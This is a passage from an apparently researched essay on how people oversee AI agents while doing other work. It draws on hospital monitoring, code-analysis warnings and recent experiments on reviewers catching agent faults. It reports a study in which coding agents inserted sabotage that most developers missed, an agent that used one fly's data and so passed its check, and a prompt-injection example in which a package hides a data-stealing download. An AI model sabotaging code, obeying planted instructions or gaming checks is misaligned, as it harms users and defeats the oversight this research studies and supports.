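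Seeded tests avoid that problem. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers at a 719-bed hospital fed fake heart rhythms into the monitoring system of an emergency department where nobody had the specific job of watching it. Each fake lasted three minutes and appeared to come from a patient in a room that was actually empty. Staff noticed one in 20. Two of the system's four computers didn't start, and people sitting near the screens sometimes silenced alarms without looking at them.

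The researchers then repaired the equipment, put large displays near the nurses' workstations and adjusted the alarm settings, but the department added no dedicated watchers. In the next full round of tests, staff noticed 11 of 20 test rhythms, including eight of ten fast ones but only three of ten slow ones. Some of the improvement may have come from the tests themselves, because staff had learned to expect them and the first two people to respond each time received gift certificates. Still, divided attention alone can't explain the original 5%, because half the computers didn't work.

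### How many patients one person can watch

People assigned to monitoring have limits too. In an experiment reported in *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015), 42 telemetry technicians and nurses each watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 simulated patients for four hours, while keeping records and making phone calls as they would at work. During each session, one patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that kills within minutes.

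The more patients people watched, the longer they took to report the emergency. Those watching 48 patients missed a 20-second reporting target significantly more often than any other group. With only eight or nine people in each group and one emergency per person, the experiment can't establish an exact safe limit. It does show that people can have too many patients to watch even when they have none to care for. In practice, one person may watch between 16 and 72 patients, according to Veeva's trial record *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

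At Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital group, about a dozen technicians in a central unit monitor more than a thousand patients, or over 80 each. This is possible because a program picks out the few patients who may need attention, as the cardiologist Daniel Cantillon explains in Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*. The technicians then look at those patients' charts and heart traces before deciding whether to call a nurse. The number of patients per technician is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of them each technician has to look at.

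Cantillon and colleagues studied the central unit's first 13 months, when it correctly notified the hospital's emergency team in 79% of critical events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Off-site cardiac monitoring activates intervention one hour earlier*. This figure doesn't show how nurses would have done without the unit. The hospital also began requiring doctors to give a standard reason for putting a patient on a monitor, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives*. The number of monitored patients fell by 15.5%, although the hospital was as full as before. Any improvement could be due to the technicians, the program, the new criteria or some combination of them.

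### The watcher still has to reach a busy nurse

In those 13 months, the central unit sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, about 17 a day for each unit. Dedicated watchers now monitor the screens, but nurses still have to respond to the notifications as a side duty while caring for patients.

In *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) tested this chain in six units at three hospitals. They simulated dangerous heart rhythms 62 times to time the watchers and 128 times to time the response on the units. Responses were slower when nurses felt busier and faster when the watchers sat on the same unit, but experience made no difference.

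Surprisingly, responses were also faster when the watcher called an intermediary, who then told the nurse, than when the watcher called the nurse directly. This may be because an intermediary is easier to reach than a nurse who is busy with a patient. The hospitals differed in other ways, and Segall and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited ability to separate the causes.

If a watcher notices 95% of dangerous rhythms but nurses respond in time to only 70% of calls, about two-thirds of patients get help in time. This might be one reason adding watchers has had so little measurable effect. An organisation that hires someone to review agents could have the same problem if the reviewer has to reach a developer who is in a meeting before anyone can stop the agent.

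Remote watchers also have more difficulty checking alarms. A watcher on the unit can go to the patient, as the US patient-safety agency AHRQ points out, and may find that a sensor has come loose. Someone in a remote centre has to ask someone there. For a reviewer of an AI agent, the equivalent of going to the patient would be access to the agent's full record and the systems it has changed. A reviewer could have that access remotely, so distance needn't be such a disadvantage.

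### Warnings to software developers

The best evidence that triage can work as a side duty comes from software companies. Many of them use static analysis tools, which look for bugs in code without running it. A developer decides whether each warning is worth acting on, usually while working on something else.

Facebook first ran Infer, its static analysis tool, every night on all of its Android code. The team chose 20 to 30 of the problems Infer found and assigned each to the developer who seemed best able to fix it. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), developers fixed almost none of them, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

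The team then had Infer post its warnings on new code during code review, when colleagues check a developer's change before it goes into the main codebase. The share of warnings that developers fixed rose to over 70%, with the same analysis and the same false positive rate. If a fifth of the warnings were false and developers fixed only real problems, they fixed about seven-eighths of the real ones. That compares well with the full-time security analysts, although a warning about a specific line of code is probably easier to judge than a security alarm.

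Google had a similar experience, described in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018):

| How developers received warnings | What happened |
|---|---|
| Facebook: assigned from a nightly list | Developers fixed almost none of 20 to 30 |
| Facebook: comments during code review | Developers fixed over 70% |
| Google: a dashboard, updated nightly | Few developers looked at it |
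| Google: a week set aside for warnings | Hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed 640 |
| Google: comments during code review | Reviewers asked for over 5,000 fixes a day, and people marked 250 warnings a day as not useful |

Facebook's developers gave two reasons for the difference. Someone who receives a warning about old code has to put aside their current problem and remember how the old code works, whereas during code review they are already thinking about the code. A warning during review is also more likely to be relevant to the person who receives it, because it goes to whoever wrote the change. A bug on a nightly list may have been written by someone who has left the company.

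Speed matters for the same reason. Facebook aimed for Infer to finish within 15 to 20 minutes on average, because a developer might have moved on to other work before a slower tool reported. After code joins the main codebase, warnings go to a task list instead. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), an engineer can have hundreds of tasks on that list, and important warnings can get lost among them.

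### Timing was not the only difference

Facebook's result is striking, but it compares a small batch of old bugs with a stream of new ones. Many of the bugs left in old code do little harm, because that code has survived testing and use. Developers surveyed by Google considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the main codebase.

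Google's special week supports this explanation. Hundreds of engineers made time for the warnings, so divided attention was less of an obstacle, but they fixed only 16% of those they reviewed. They filed bug reports for 44%, which suggests they thought many were valid but not urgent. Giving people time to review won't achieve much if the queue is full of items that aren't worth fixing.

To keep warnings useful, Google also requires every check that appears in code review to be easy to understand and to explain how to fix the problem. Developers can mark a warning as not useful, and Google turns off a check if too many of them do. It aims to keep "effective false positives" under 10%, which include any warning the developer doesn't act on, even if the warning was right.

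This definition makes sense for a tool that has to earn developers' trust, but it can hide real faults. About once a week, a developer complained that a certain warning was wrong. The warning was right every time, and the developers had misunderstood how the function worked. Google rewrote the message and the complaints stopped. If the team had looked only at how often people rejected the warning, it might have turned off a check that worked.

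Code review also gives developers a reason to respond to warnings. Google's reviewers usually don't approve a change until its author has dealt with every comment, including the automated ones, so acting on a warning helps the developer finish their primary task. In terms of the incentive models, the employer has tied hard-to-measure work to work that people already want to finish.

Developers can fix most of the warnings they get without learning to avoid the mistake. *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, from Amazon, proposes counting, alongside the fix rate, how often developers write relevant code that doesn't trigger the warning. For agents, a comparable measure would be whether developers start giving clearer instructions or stricter limits after they catch a fault.

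### When a separate list does work

Facebook's security tool, Zoncolan, shows what happened when the people who received a separate list were specialists. It looks for ways in which an attacker could reach private data or take over an account, and it sends its findings to different people:

- If a type of warning is very reliable, the tool comments directly on the developer's change.
- If a warning is less certain, it goes to a security engineer who is on call, has limited time for this work, and can block the change.
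- The remaining warnings go on a list that security engineers search when they review a project.

In six months, people using Zoncolan stopped 211 severe problems during code review and found 122 in existing code. They acted on about 80% of the tool's findings overall. So the separate list was useful to security engineers, even though Infer's nightly list had failed with ordinary developers. This suggests that a backlog needs someone whose job includes working through it. But the comparison between dedicated reviewers and developers isn't clean, because the two tools look for different bugs and a security hole is a better reason to change old code than a possible crash.

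Google's 10% limit on false alerts could rule out a useful monitor. In the example of 10,000 agent sessions, the monitor caught nine of the ten bad sessions, but 92% of its alerts were false, so Google's rule would require switching it off. That would be a poor decision if a bad session could destroy a company's data. One way around this is Facebook's approach, which accepts more false positives for security problems than for ordinary bugs and sends the doubtful cases to an expert instead of every developer.

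### How closely these jobs resemble reviewing agents

In all three fields, an alert is more useful to someone who already knows the situation. A developer knows their own code and a nurse on the ward can look at the patient, but a security analyst often has to work out what a stranger was trying to do. An analyst who reviews flagged agent sessions is in much the same position as the security analyst.

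Reviewing an agent's code after it is written is most like the work in the software studies. The developer is looking at a change that hasn't shipped yet, and a warning can point to a particular line. The main difference is that the developer didn't write the code. They may know what they asked for but not have the details in mind, so good timing could help less than it did at Facebook.

Permission prompts have some of the same advantages, since they go to the person who gave the agent its task, and the agent waits for an answer before acting. But that person may have turned to other work by the time a prompt arrives, and most prompts concern sound actions. Facebook's developers got specific warnings that were mostly right, whereas a run of routine prompts can lead to approval fatigue.

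Watching an agent live is more like watching heart monitors, particularly if the agent can do irreversible damage within seconds. Most agent actions are less urgent than a cardiac arrest, and software can pause an agent while a person thinks. An organisation that uses such pauses can tolerate a slower reviewer than a hospital can.

Of the three fields, only security involves people who may be trying to avoid detection. An agent that misunderstands its task is like a program with a bug, and the developer is well placed to notice because they know what they wanted. But if an agent conceals what it is doing, or an attacker has planted instructions for it, its output may look exactly like what the developer asked for. Knowing the task then helps less, and the reviewer needs to know what an attack looks like.

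## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Researchers have recently begun running experiments in which people supervise AI agents, in several cases while doing other work. These experiments are much closer to the situation of the developer with the billing bug than studies of people watching engine gauges or heart monitors are. They show the mistakes people make when checking an agent and some of what helps. None of them compares people supervising the same agent with and without other work, so they don't show whether a dedicated reviewer would do better. A published experiment that makes this comparison may exist, but none has turned up.

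### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In the largest experiment, Anthropic compared people with the automated check in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

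Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the check's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. People who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, and if they made up more of the later group, the difference would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

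The rarity of dangerous commands probably doesn't explain such a low rate by itself. In the picture searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people found 70% of the tools even when only one picture in 100 contained one. But they knew they were looking for tools, whereas the testers didn't know the study was about dangerous commands. Testers who had been told to look for dangerous commands might have refused far more of them. Many developers are in a similar position to the testers, because nobody has assigned them the job of reviewing.

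### What a person adds to the automated check

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused only six that the check allowed. Together with the totals, these two numbers are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
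| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). The check alone stopped 89.0%, so adding human review of every prompt would have stopped six more.

People caught 5% of the commands that the check missed (6 of 116), but 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 such experiments. Some commands probably seemed harmless enough that both people and the check missed them. People's overall detection rate was already low, and it overstates how well they back up the check.

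Human review may still be useful once a check is in place. People might catch far more if they saw only the few commands that the check couldn't clearly classify, but the experiment didn't test this.

The low detection rate also doesn't prove that the testers couldn't recognise danger, since they may have been very reluctant to refuse anything. Under the formula for misses given earlier, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of sound actions catches 64% of the faults. The same reviewer would catch only 14%, about the same as the testers, if they wrongly rejected one sound action in 1,000.

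Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the check rejected in this experiment, but a readiness to block is unlikely to explain the check's whole advantage. If the check were only as skilled as that reviewer, it would have to block about 22% of sound actions to catch 89% of the faults, and nearly every long session would then include a block. At Gusto, a company that uses the check, only about 10% of sessions include one.

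### How far the result applies to real work

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing they cared about at risk, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer who could lose their own database to a single command. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. It isn't clear which effect was stronger.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making the check the default. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that the check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

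His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks ordinary, but it runs a second package that steals data. Anthropic's experiment with the testers used clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how well people or the check would catch one that looks ordinary.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other,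 the percentages will differ even if the modes are equally safe.

### Checks that could not reveal the fault

A reviewer can recognise a dangerous command by reading it, but faulty code may look right and pass its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants had no other work to do at the same time.

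They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a usable result. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each defect:

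| Step reached | Number of defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps.)

People nearly always did some extra checking, but it produced evidence of the defect in only about half the cases. Once they had the evidence, they usually recognised the problem and fixed it. Telling reviewers to check more may therefore achieve little if they don't know what to test. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which can look like a review even if no one has thought about what might be wrong.

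People were almost as confident when they failed to fix the defect as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. A manager will therefore learn very little by asking a reviewer "Are you sure?" Asking how thoroughly they checked may be slightly more useful, since people rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

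They also spent longer on tasks when they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it. More time may help people find defects, but anyone who found one also had to fix it, which probably explains part of the difference.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the missing refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Skill also seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

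Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks. They then saw which of their solutions had been correct, and in the next three tasks they fixed 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they were better at recognising what they had found. The feedback may have caused this, or people may have improved with practice. The experiment can't separate the two because every participant received feedback. If feedback was the cause, seeded tests would work better when reviewers find out afterwards what they missed.

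Any extra alertness after a visible failure may not last long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence, but the pattern resembles the fading benefit of a period of monitoring gauges by hand.

Comparing the 39% with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment doesn't show the effect of undivided attention, because the experiments are too different. One used hidden bugs in code that people had been told might be wrong, and the other used dangerous commands in prompts that people had no special reason to suspect.

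### Displays for people who are busy with something else

If people miss faults because they are looking at something else, a better display might help. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sidekick* with 30 people who solved two-digit sums while an agent copied students' marks into a spreadsheet. The agent filled three columns of 16 entries and deliberately introduced two errors after filling each one. Each session lasted eight minutes.

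Participants gained one point for a correct sum and lost one for a wrong answer. They gained three points for a correct spreadsheet entry and lost 12 for a wrong one, so correcting an error was worth as much as 15 correct sums. The researchers chose this penalty after pilot studies, in which people overlooked errors if the penalty was smaller and were put off using the agent if it was larger. These pilot results fit the incentive models, even though participants' pay didn't depend on their score.

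Each person tried four arrangements:

- doing both tasks by hand;
- using the agent with an ordinary chat window that showed its messages;
- using the agent with the chat window and a small display that was always visible, with a text summary of what the agent was doing;
- using the agent with Sidekick, whose small display also included a screenshot and changed from green to yellow, orange and red as the agent's failures mounted up.

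With Sidekick, people who returned to the agent also got a replay of what it had done, with a spoken summary.

| | Chat only | Chat and text display | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Times people switched tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent on the agent each time | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

People left about half as many errors with Sidekick, and their arithmetic scores, how often they switched tasks and how long they watched the agent did not differ significantly. With a sample of 30, a small drop in arithmetic scores could have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely. So it seems that people who supervise an agent as a side duty can catch some of the errors they would otherwise miss without doing much worse at their primary task.

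Sidekick's advantage was less clear when both tasks counted. People averaged a total score of 162 with Sidekick and 148 with chat alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were well above the 115 that people scored by hand. Distracted people supervising an agent that made deliberate errors still did better than people with no agent, at least under these scoring rules.

The text display didn't help because people had to read it. One participant said it was impossible to do the calculation and see the text at the same time, as Wickens's model would predict for two tasks that both need focal vision and thought. A change of colour can draw people's attention without any reading, but the text display's colour never changed. One participant said this "made it seem everything was fine". A display that always looks normal may be worse than none, because people take it as a reason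 not to check.

Given the number of errors left, the spreadsheet score of 69 for people with the text display implies about 32 correct entries, compared with about 36 for people who had only the chat window. The people with the text display may have been slower to notice when the agent got stuck, but the difference could also be due to chance.

Besides showing colours, Sidekick used a second AI model to compare screenshots from before and after each action and judge whether the action had worked. The software paused the agent when the display turned red, and the agent also waited while people watched the replay. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the colours and how much from the automated monitor, the pauses or the replay. The display turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so a single wrong mark might not have changed it.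 The replay may have helped more with errors like that.

Some participants disliked having so much information. One found that it split their attention and would have preferred a simple colour signal on demand. Developers who oversee an agent while coding might reasonably start with one signal that changes only when the agent needs them, with the details shown on click.

### Several agents at once

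Developers increasingly run several agents at once, which makes it harder to know which one needs attention. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help with this. It plans which tasks can run in parallel, logs each agent's work, and shows all the agents on a dashboard where a card blinks if an agent is stuck or has a question. Sixteen developers spent up to 20 minutes on each of two small projects, one with the tool and one without.

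| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | | |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| **Self-reported, from 1 to 7** | | |
| Effort of keeping track of the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
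| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

In the measured results, developers completed tasks 63% faster and ran about one more agent at their busiest. The improvement in noticing was only self-reported, and *Looks Fine to Me* gives reason not to rely on people's own view of how well they are doing. Developers also reported no significant increase in their sense of control or in their ability to redirect an agent that was going wrong.

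Long and colleagues also didn't measure whether developers caught more mistakes. They confirmed that each completed task matched a change in the code, but didn't require participants to review that code. Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference in how easy the agents' output was to verify, four found it easier with the tool and three found it easier without it.

Faster work could make review worse. Developers averaged about 3.9 minutes per completed task without the tool and about 2.4 with it. If they still caught the same share of mistakes, the number they missed per hour would rise by 63% because they completed more tasks. If they also checked each task less carefully, that number would rise further.

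Several participants thought they had become less involved. One tended to keep moving forward instead of asking follow-up questions and inspecting the work in depth. Two others said that switching between agents, as they normally did, reminded them what each one was doing. A dashboard reduces that switching, and perhaps also the familiarity with the work that came with it. That familiarity matters more for a developer who has to correct the agent than for someone who only has to notice that it has stopped.

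The experiment in *Coding with "Enemy"* (Ye, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which Long and colleagues cite, did measure detection. More than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage into the code, and 94% failed to detect it. Explicit warnings from a monitor seem to have helped a lot, but 56% of the developers who received one still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alert.

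### Supervising an agent alongside real work

The experiment that comes closest to testing staffing took place in customer service. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba for 17 days in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an agent that handled simple customer chats while still handling other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. An algorithm alerted the supervising workers if a chat seemed to be going wrong, and they could also take over without an alert.

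Customers rated the chats from 1 to 5. For the kind of chat that the agent could handle, average ratings were 0.41 points lower in the group with the agent. The result depended on how the chat went:

| What happened in the chat | Share of supervised chats | Rating compared with similar chats handled by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alerted the worker to a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44% | No significant difference |
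| Algorithm alerted the worker to a frustrated customer | 9% | 0.93 lower |
| Worker took over without an alert | 12% | 0.52 lower |
| Agent handled the whole chat | 35% | 0.86 lower |

Workers did well at rescuing chats when they took over because a problem was beyond the agent's abilities. They did much worse when the algorithm alerted them to a frustrated customer. These alerts tended to come late in the conversation, and workers then sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other takeovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of saving the chat. A reviewer of AI agents who is alerted late could likewise have less left to save and try less hard to save it.

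Workers started about one in five takeovers on their own, and the algorithm prompted the rest. Ratings fell less when workers stepped in on their own than when they responded to an alert about frustration, probably because they stepped in earlier. But they may also have picked chats that were easier to save.

Supervising the agent didn't harm the workers' other chats. Those chats were rated 0.09 points higher than in the group without the agent and were slightly shorter. Workers also switched away from them less often. Wang and colleagues think the agent had freed some of the workers' attention. The extra load was small, since only about 6% of all chats were of a kind the agent could handle. A developer who spends half the day answering an agent's prompts might not benefit in the same way.

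Pay may also have played a part. Workers could earn a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, but their pay for the agent's kind of chat depended on volume. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people paid this way will put their effort into the work that earns the bonus. The experiment can't show whether that happened, because it didn't vary the pay. Much of the fall in ratings probably had another cause, since customers rated chats lower even when the agent resolved them alone. These customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so they may just have disliked how the agent communicated.

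Wang and colleagues discuss whether a company should have specialist supervisors. They expect specialists to notice frustration earlier and respond more willingly, but also to lose touch with ordinary customer problems and become exhausted from dealing with angry people all day. These predictions are reasonable, but no one in the experiment had supervision as their only job. The agent was a 2024 system that handled only standard requests and needed help far more often than current agents would.

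*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment on websites with manipulative designs. Participants completed eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of an agent doing eight others, letting the video play to approve the agent's actions and skipping ahead to object. Watching was all they had to do during the recordings, so there was no side duty to compare it with. The Sidekick experiment has the opposite limitation, because it had no condition in which people supervised the spreadsheet agent without also solving sums. Adding one would have allowed the comparison.

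## Interviews and usage records: how people oversee agents during their own work

In experiments, researchers usually choose the task and plant the faults, but in their own work people decide when to check an agent and how closely. Interviews and usage records show some of those choices, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the agents made.

### When developers check

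Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted. Some kept a list of things the agent must never delete, or a file of standing instructions that they kept improving, while others left the default settings alone. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into pieces small enough to test one at a time.

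They rarely watched the agent run. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who read it only skimmed. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a mid-run correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people didn't need to watch small tasks because the results arrived soon. The sampling model supports this. If the best interval between looks is 10 minutes, as in the earlier example, a five-minute task needs only one check, at the end. But that check comes too late if the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

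Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward, and they did more of this when more was at stake. One read and approved every line because colleagues might rely on the developer's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had generous budgets for using agents. They were also experienced and gave agents fairly small tasks. Someone who leaves an agent running for three hours might need to watch it more, and a less experienced developer might review less well.

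### What people do while they wait

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents, including designers and researchers as well as engineers. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch its errors. This seems to contradict the other interviews, but the two groups did different kinds of work, and "watching" can mean anything from a glance to several minutes of reading.

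Watching occasionally helped, as when someone stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. More often, people couldn't follow the agent's log and felt they were wasting their time. Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work during waits, and seven went on their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they intended.

Pu and colleagues recorded what 16 people did while waiting for an agent to build small web tools or make short videos. Half the waits lasted 76 seconds or less. Participants spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs and left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits. They knew they were being recorded and had no deadlines for other work, so people may well leave more often during real work.

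The researchers also tested Sidecar, an AI side panel (unrelated to the Sidekick display in the spreadsheet experiment). It lists decisions the agent made without instructions from the user and suggests ideas to explore. With Sidecar, people spent 13% of waiting time on other tabs and left during only seven of 63 waits. Some realised that their prompts had left important things open, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work.

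Sidecar also increased people's mental workload, and the researchers didn't measure whether people caught more of the agent's mistakes. Sidecar probably suits someone whose main focus at that moment is the task the agent is doing. A developer who writes release notes while the agent works would have to give up some of that time to use it.

### Four shortcuts for reviewing finished work

Agents produce more material than most people can read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. To check the two city names against all the messages, a reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour.

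The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed dealt with this by taking four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | What it saves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the plan instead of the work | A plan is much shorter than the code | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is right | Test results take seconds to read | The tests may not cover the fault |
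| Skimming the output or the agent's summary | It can reveal a missing file or a pointless function | A small error looks normal, and the summary may be wrong |
| Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject | The developer doesn't have to learn the subject first | The developer may not recognise a fault |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since nobody could read everything, but some are riskier than they look.

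Passing tests is weak evidence of correctness if the tests are narrow. In the experiment with hidden defects, people fixed only 39% of the faults in code that had passed its tests. Passi and Singh saw a similar problem in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate each fly's average speed, then average those figures across the group. The agent instead used a single fly's data for all of them.

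That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the allowed margin, and the team at first believed the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With a different group of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

Skimming works better when the reviewer knows what a correct result has to look like. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, because a walking fly moves them alternately. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

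That quick check can still miss a subtler error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this will shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without an error, and the graph looks plausible.

Developers who work on unfamiliar subjects can review diligently and still miss faults. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding it all looked fine. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed. Agreement is reassuring if the agents' errors are unrelated, but an ambiguous prompt can mislead both in the same way.

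### When reviewing feels pointless

Developers need the agent's work to succeed, but some people have to review AI systems whose results hardly affect their own work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors had to review an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The assistant was a chatbot rather than an agent that runs commands, but the job resembles reviewing an agent's records afterwards as a side duty.

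The workload was manageable, but it bothered the tutors that the work was repetitive and didn't seem worth doing. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students, not to check an AI. The tutors mentioned the review task less and less in their weekly meetings.

The tutors also couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The course's lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before they changed what students saw, so the team used them to adjust the assistant only once, in the ninth week. Several tutors weren't sure what to look for. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. If reviewers don't agree on what counts as a fault, an organisation can't calculate their detection rate, however carefully they read.

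In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues also gave the tutors new tools, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. Afterwards, all but one of the tutors felt more competent at the task. With so few people and several changes at once, it isn't clear which change helped. The researchers didn't count missed faults, so their study doesn't show whether bored tutors reviewed worse.

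The tutors already had enough time, so more of it wouldn't have solved their main problem. Making them dedicated reviewers might even have made it worse, because they would have lost their contact with students and colleagues and kept only the repetitive part of the job. Faas and colleagues suggest that contact with other people matters more when oversight is someone's main task. Whether oversight is a main task or a side duty, an organisation can tell reviewers what counts as a fault and what happened after they reported one.

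The minimum workload also left much of the assistant's activity unread. Eight tutors each reviewing five conversations a week would read about 480 in 12 weeks, while students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If each interaction was a separate conversation, the tutors had to read only about a fifth of them. Even if they caught every fault in those conversations, they would have missed most faults overall, unless they read more than required or chose conversations that were more likely to contain faults.

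### What approval records can and can't reveal

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. As the earlier example of two reviewers showed, the high approval rate doesn't establish that people click by reflex. The contrast with plans doesn't establish it either, because equally careful reading could produce both figures if plans need changing far more often than commands do.

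Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of faulty items and 1% of sound ones. If 2% of commands are faulty, the reviewer approves about 97% of all commands. If 43% of plans need changing, the same reviewer rejects about 39% of all plans. The fault rates could plausibly differ this much because a plan is often a first attempt at finding out what the user wants, and rejecting it can be an ordinary part of the conversation.

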